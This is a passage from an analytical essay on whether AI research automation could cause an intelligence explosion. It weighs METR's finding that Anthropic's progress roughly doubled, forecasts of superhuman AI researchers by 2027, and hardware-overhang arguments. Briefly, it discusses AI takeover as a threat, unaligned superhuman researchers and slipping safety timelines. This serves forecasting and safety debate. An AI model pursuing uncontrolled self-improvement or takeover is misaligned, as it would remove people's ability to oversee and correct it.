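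Davidson, the Forethought researcher, thinks a better learning algorithm would need far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so such algorithms must be possible. But the teenager has already had years of practice at seeing and moving, so 20 hours somewhat understates the data needed. A better algorithm also can't learn from results that don't exist yet. It might take 60 years, for example, to find out whether a drug slows ageing.

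The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once sided with the sceptics, suspecting that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study he commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in law or medicine, so automated researchers could do it too. However, the study looked at public pre-training data, so it provides little evidence about the specialised exercises that companies like McIntyre's sell.

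Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't game. Patel suggested several measures of general progress, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that advances in one area of AI tend to help in others. Researchers invented the design behind today's language models to translate text, and it also worked for images.

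The systems of late 2026 give both sides some support. As Patel says, GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't do his video editor's job. He expects AI that is exceptionally good at AI research to close such gaps within about a year. Reed's argument implies that an AI could be superb at research for years before it was good at most other work. Either way, a shortage of data would only delay a general superintelligence, and Transformer reports that the two sides disagree mainly about whether the delay would last months or decades.

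### Friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) that self-improvement is real but loses too much along the way to cause a fast takeoff. Automated research works well when there is one number to improve, such as a model's error at predicting text, but building a leading model means improving many things at once without making any of them worse. In post-training, the later stage that makes a model useful, Lambert estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty. He remembers similar excitement during his PhD about AutoML, software for designing models automatically, but it never changed his job.

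Adding more AI agents also has diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think up 300 useful tasks a day. Agents running on the same model also tend to have similar ideas. Company politics could slow progress as well, because research computing costs billions of dollars and Lambert doubts that executives would let an AI experiment with that much unsupervised. He expected progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

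Lambert (2026) kept to this view in *Where I stand on RSI* in September, although an interview with an OpenAI researcher had made him realize how much thousands of agents could speed up work in the short term. He said that a foundational, imaginative breakthrough by AI would make him reconsider. He also collected guesses about when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman said about two years, which Beren Millidge found plausible. Charlie O'Neill said five to ten years, because somebody still has to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next.

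That skill may be easier to automate than it sounds. In a comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. AI systems could also direct other AI systems, which would remove the limit of 30 or 40 agents that a human can direct, although Lambert expects them to run out of useful tasks too.

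Whether friction stops the loop depends on how strong the loop would otherwise be. If its strength is 1.2 and friction reduces that by a quarter, it falls below 1, to 0.9, and progress fades. If its strength is 2, the same reduction leaves 1.5, and progress still accelerates. Lambert doesn't estimate the loop's strength or how much friction reduces it, so his argument makes a slower takeoff more likely but can't rule out a fast one.

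### Factories, energy and robots

The engineer George Hotz believed in a hard takeoff until he started making things. His company sells a device about as complicated as a mobile phone. His essay *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) describes suppliers who send the wrong part, components that fail after 20 minutes, and shipping from China that takes three weeks however intelligent the customer is. Making a chip takes three months. Hotz suspects that people who predict a takeoff would struggle to change a bicycle tyre, even with advice from a superintelligent ChatGPT. Until robots can do such jobs, an AI needs people to do them, and the robots must themselves be made in factories.

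Thorstad adds that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly risks overheating, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forethought points out that a software explosion would avoid most of these delays. If AI did need more chips, its earnings could help pay for them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour doing the work of a human professional. Investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips, and AI workers would help speed up production. Competition among AI workers would eventually lower what each could earn,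 but the early profits could pay for many factories.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone can sustain acceleration at about 50%. The figure is 65% for better chip technology and 80% for building more chips. On these rough judgements, the feedback loops most likely to keep accelerating are the ones that involve factories and therefore take longest. Physical limits could thus turn a hard takeoff into a soft one, but they are a weaker reason to expect no takeoff at all.

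### Thorstad's and Naam's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues that an explosion would require growth to keep accelerating while AI improved by several orders of magnitude, so every major obstacle would have to be overcome. He doesn't claim that any of these obstacles makes an explosion impossible, but he says nobody has produced enough evidence to expect such unusual growth. Rapid growth often ends early. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but Thorstad cites a later projection that it will level off at around 11 billion. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes the related point that the first half of an S-curve, which eventually flattens, looks exactly like exponential growth.

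Research also tends to become less productive over time. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. AI researchers would still face the harder problems that remain.

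Thorstad also finds the arguments for an explosion weak. The philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that more intelligent designers would build proportionately more intelligent machines. He pointed out that Alan Turing had designed a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance, though the difference in their ability was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Turing's ability to design machines was also distinct from his intelligence, and some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at design.

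This is a good case against confident forecasts of unlimited growth. It is weaker against a hard takeoff, which requires AI to become much better than the best humans but not thousands of times more intelligent. Falling research productivity doesn't rule out a hard takeoff either, as long as r stays above 1.

One of Thorstad's premises now needs amending. He wrote that exponential growth in computing had brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting, and invited his opponents to name a better measure. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that leading AI systems can complete. It grew exponentially between 2019 and early 2025, doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. But training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, so performance still rose more slowly than the compute used, as Thorstad had argued.

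In September, the technology writer Naam (2026) used newer data to make the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The economics blogger Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's four main arguments: AI can automate only short stretches of AI research, each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, further progress will take exponentially more chips and money, and there is no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

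Naam draws on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, who take the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic at face value and estimate that the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that their productivity had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. With those figures, the same calculation gives about 14% to 30%, so the loop would need to be three to seven times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

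Patel accepts that today's AI is worse than people at most jobs. He expects this to change because AI research resembles mathematics, in that a computer can check many of the results. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks that once AI is as good at AI research as it is at mathematics, a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The comparison supports his view for tasks whose results can be checked quickly and with little compute. But AI research often requires training runs to test ideas, and mathematical proofs don't, so Patel's argument is strongest if σ is high.

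The rising cost of progress is the best supported of Naam's four premises. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, found that each unit of progress has become more expensive, but also that progress has accelerated. METR reported in November that AI was probably responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Two months on, Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration therefore looks wrong. His conclusion about the loop could still be right, because progress might not keep accelerating once companies stop adding money and chips.

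## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR judged that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is probably improving them about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is probably the main reason (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

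### What METR measured

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

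Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Before October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, they have risen by about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

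Adding models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have lagged behind its rivals in 2025 and made part of its later progress by catching up, in which case 1.4 is more accurate. Alternatively, rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, which would have inflated the older scores and hidden some of the real acceleration.

METR's overall figure of about two is therefore based on more than the index. Most of the team agreed on it, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

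Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the newer internal models don't fit a pattern in which scores jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April, and then rose at the old pace. The public models alone could support that pattern, but including the internal ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. There may have been both a jump and faster growth afterward. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the scores well.

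### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.7 times the old rate if the effects of the different causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, and that AI later became the main cause. The interviews gave some support to both explanations. One researcher said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments untried, and that with AI they now test far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

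A new training method could also explain much of the change. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the best score from any company on the original index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. AI agents could do little useful research at the time. In a separate analysis, it found that progress had sped up on three of four public measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models.

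nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), responded to METR by looking at each company separately. The 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show nothing like it until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Since each company sped up only once, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

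This explanation also fits the public scores. OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, so a year of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show that AI assistance is the cause. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give METR's judgement more weight. But METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR replied that readers must now rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

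### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
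- The acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research, rather than from more compute or other inputs.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The case is less clear than the headline figure of two suggests, because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the average over about 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate. If Anthropic had once sustained 20 points a year instead of 15, for example, the current pace of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast. METR also warned that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could exaggerate the change.

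Anthropic's estimates have moved towards the threshold. In April, it described AI's contribution as "well short" of a sustained doubling. In its August risk report, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

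METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had been harsher about the February report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied on a survey of too few staff, counted one missing answer as negative, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR now thinks this is happening.

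### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one input. Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster.

AI capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each grows fourfold a year, so effective compute grows 16-fold. At double that pace, effective compute would grow 256-fold in a year, as much as it used to grow in two. If training compute still grows only fourfold, the algorithms must improve 64-fold, which used to take three years, so algorithmic progress has to run three times as fast. Under Cotra's own assumptions, it would have to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are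 uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb–Douglas, in which the two are about equally important:

> research output ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, doubling research output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to supply more and more labour just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, the uplift must now be about tenfold. This means it is as if each researcher could read, talk and think ten times faster, as well as write code ten times faster, which is different from having nine assistants.

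The equal weighting of labour and compute matters most to this estimate, because small changes in it have large effects:

| Weight of labour | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, used Ryan Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 and calculated that Anthropic would need about 3.5 times the labour to double its research speed. Cotra's figures are higher mainly because they include the step about training compute, which Kwa's calculation leaves out.

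The square-root formula also assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1. If σ were 0.5, extra labour could at most double research output, so output could not triple. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against a severe shortage of compute for experiments, provided that AI caused the acceleration.

Every doubt about METR's estimate also applies to Cotra's. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, algorithms in the example above need to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes 3.2 times as much labour instead of nine times as much.

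### Why staff surveys mislead

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average was about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect in 2026, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to doubt self-reports of how much AI speeds up work.

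Researchers have struggled to get a better answer from newer trials. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the people who gained most from AI. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long they had spent on any one task.

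AI can also speed up work more than it raises the work's value. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had made them three times as fast, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason is that people use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish a 20-hour job in one hour, but the whole job is worth only as much as one hour of the researcher's normal work. The researcher has worked 20 times as fast but produced no more value than in a normal hour.

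Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter way to interpret such figures. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI tools if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Few people polled about their own work will have made that comparison. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

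### Code and tasks

Records of output don't depend on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. The company cautions in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Kwa used the same figure to estimate how much more research each person was doing. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, producing eight times as much code multiplies their total output by √8, or about 2.8. The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for a wide range of assumptions about how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time to other work, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they will have moved time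 to coding, so each hour needs to produce less.

The content of the code matters more. In METR's early trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long for the same job, a version of Kwa's model that separates routine code from important code gives a gain of only about two times. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5 times from coding agents alone. AI's help with other work and better models since July would raise that estimate, but it is still far below Cotra's figure of ten.

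Anthropic also tracks how much of its own work Claude does, by dividing model development into 378 kinds of task and rating each one every month. In March 2026, Claude led 1% of the work, meaning it took a broad request and did most of the job before a person approved the result. By August the share was 26%, though Claude had not fully automated any of the tasks, according to Globaia. Claude produced the ratings, which matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were almost always within one level.

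Claude's share of the work has grown quickly, but that share doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. According to Epoch AI's map of research work at leading companies, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on, divide up the compute and decide what to release. If those decisions delay the rest of the work, automating more code will bring smaller and smaller gains.

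### Whether the acceleration compounds

One year of scores can't show whether Anthropic's progress will keep accelerating or has settled at a faster but steady pace. Suppose one company gains 29 points over a year at a constant rate, while another's rate climbs evenly from 22 to 36 points a year. Both gain 29 points, and halfway through the year they are less than two points apart. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, two versions of the same model differ by about that much. Epoch AI's error range for a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points on the original index.

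AI's help could be growing, and the self-improvement loop getting stronger, even if the pace of progress holds steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, AI has to contribute more each month just to keep progress at twice the old rate.

METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, it said it might be missing some, and Anthropic redacted details about them. Several forecasters have already moved their dates for superhuman AI researchers earlier because of the findings, though a one-time gain would support those forecasts much less.

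### Whether it extends to poorly specified tasks

The index consists of tasks that people can clearly specify and grade, which are also the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on them could speed up while AI improves much more slowly at choosing research directions, where it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's first results on this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon measure. Models were still improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its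 staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing a useful test is part of AI research, so the first result is evidence about how much of the loop AI can take over. It also contrasts with Claude Mythos Preview, which did well against human researchers at making research decisions. A model may be good at picking the next step in an existing project but poor at inventing a project worth doing. People at Anthropic could make up for that weakness while AI ran more of their experiments, but a seed AI working without people would have to overcome it by itself.

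## How soon could takeoff begin, and what difference would an early start make?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains a public model of how AI might take over AI research and then improve itself. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from writing all of a company's code to superintelligence during 2027. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later. They have since moved their forecasts several years later, and then earlier again.

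### The AI Futures Model

The model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff.
2. **Automating research judgement.** AI learns to choose research directions, pick experiments and interpret the results, a skill the forecasters call research taste. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", at which point the company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI.
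3. **Full self-improvement.** AI improves itself without people. It first matches top experts at virtually all mental work, then becomes superintelligent. The model counts an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the typical professional.

Coding and judgement have separate stages because they help in different ways. Faster coding lets a company set up its experiments sooner, but the experiments still need chips, so faster coding eventually stops helping. Better judgement gets more from each experiment. In the third stage, the loop can speed up without extra chips only if AI's judgement improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. This is similar to the balance that r measures.

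In the December 2025 version, the typical run failed this test. If only judgement improved, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of runs.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate the time from automated coding to superintelligence. Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, partly because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Lifland's median date for automated coding was mid-2032, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague, chose 2030.

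### The revisions of 2026

By August 2026, the dates had moved closer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for an automated coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
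| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A simple calculation shows where such dates come from. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 100% over their unaided speed. An automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. If the gain doubles every five months, it would reach 1,900% after just over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, the date would be early 2030.

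The August update also lowered the model's estimated probability of a very fast takeoff by including the time needed to train a new AI before better software can have its full effect. Ord's argument about generation times also suggests that a very fast takeoff is less likely.

The forecasts changed again in November because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone must have made progress 1.7 times as fast. The August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

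All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had expected one soonest, and had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
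|---|---|
| Keep only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research from each point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend what staff say about their own speed-up | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since they rely heavily on data from one company. The earliest date also comes from discarding nearly all of the model's runs. Lifland and colleagues couldn't determine why the model had been wrong. If it was wrong because it leaves out something important, the remaining runs may match reality by luck and predict the next year badly. When they also required runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

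In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) suggests that more computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. By one model, twice the usual experiment compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as much as seven times faster. On the same model, a gain that large would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to have its latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The typical answer was 40%, which implies a gain of about 1.3 times. This understates the total gain from AI because the comparison was with an older model rather than with no AI.

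### Longer forecasts and the record so far

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will speed up its own development enough to matter greatly, on a fixed stock of chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

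A forecast can give a 20% chance by 2029 and still have a median of 2040. Erdil thinks the feedback loop will probably be too weak to cause an explosion soon, but if he is wrong, the change could come quickly. He and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

Other forecasts lie in between. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

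Past forecasts mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

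The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one in September 2026. Forecasts about the economy were much more accurate, since most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's comparison is therefore a stronger reason to expect early automation of coding than early AI that can do every expert's job.

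*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, though somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. By August, they put the pace at 70–90%. In November, they calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. AI can be ahead of the scenario in speeding up research while lagging behind it on other measures.

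### Why an early start could be softer

An earlier takeoff might be slower because the new AI would have fewer chips to use. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a 2010 philosophy conference paper. They were responding to predictions that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI within decades. Sandberg summarised their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

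If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will appear as soon as somebody can afford a computer big enough to run it. There will be little spare capacity for copies, and the AI's growth will depend on how fast people can make more chips.

If software holds AI back, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the necessary ideas. Adding researchers may not help much, and Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. By the time the last idea arrives, there are already enough chips to run a vast number of copies of the AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses its title term for this situation, in which one powerful AI can become many almost at once. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that a late and smooth takeoff is hard to argue for coherently.

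Suppose an AI researcher arrives when the world has one unit of compute, enough to run 10,000 copies, and the copies take three months to double software efficiency for the first time. Now suppose the same AI arrives when the world has 100 units. In the Jones model, the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power λ, which accounts for duplicated work. With λ at 0.6, 100 times the compute makes progress about 16 times as fast.

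| | 1 unit of compute | 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the AI | 10,000 | 1 million |
| First doubling of efficiency | 3 months | 6 days |
| Ten doublings, if r is 2 | 14 months | 4 weeks |
| Ten doublings, if r is 0.86 | 42 months | 11 weeks |

With 100 units, even a loop that is slowing down (the bottom row) completes ten doublings within three months. If each new model takes months to train, improvement would come in a few large jumps instead, but more chips would make each jump larger.

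Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total computing power of all AI chips grows at the same rate, an AI arriving in 2032 would have about 100 times as much computing power available as the same AI arriving in 2027.

### Why an early start might still be hard

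Sandberg pictures an early AI with few copies, which doesn't fit today's systems well. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. A takeoff that starts early may therefore be softer than one that starts late, but still hard.

An early AI would also have fewer chips but probably a higher r, because more of the easy software improvements would remain.

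In the AI Futures Model of December 2025, takeoff tended to be faster when it started earlier. Doublings sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs where superhuman coding arrived in 2027. Some settings make AI more helpful to researchers at every stage, which makes takeoff start earlier and proceed faster.

This doesn't contradict Shulman and Sandberg, who compared the same AI at two dates, because early and late AI in the model differ in other ways too. Similarly, if patients who fall ill sooner after an infection get sicker, a stronger virus may be causing both. A takeoff that began in 2027 would be evidence of a strong loop, but delaying the same loop until there were more chips could make it even faster. Kokotajlo doubted the model's pattern for this reason and expected a late takeoff to be extremely fast.

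### The cost of an early start

An early start leaves less time for safety research and law. In the example above, with r at 2, an AI that starts in 2027 with one unit of compute completes its ten doublings in 14 months. One that starts five years later completes them in four weeks. Counting from 2027, the late start gives people over four times as long overall, but much less time after the self-improvement loop has started.

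Which of these is better depends on how useful the earlier years are. Legislatures can use them to pass laws and train inspectors, and researchers can study weaker systems. But researchers can't test their methods on a self-improving AI until it exists, and governments may not act until they see it. Shulman and Sandberg worried that if a sudden breakthrough followed a long period of disappointing progress, most societies would be unprepared and the first developer would have a strong reason to cut corners.

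If takeoff began in 2027, people might be too unprepared for a softer takeoff to help much. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it pursue the goals they intend. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it. Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it were built in 2027. He reports that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. But Mowshowitz warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year.

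Delay also has drawbacks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people alive today, who will all eventually die without some great medical advance, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations. If the lives that extinction would prevent also count, a delay that makes extinction less likely is worth much more.

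### Does a pause create an overhang?

Some opponents of a pause in AI development use the overhang argument. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely, leave safety researchers studying outdated models, and drive research underground or to countries with looser rules.

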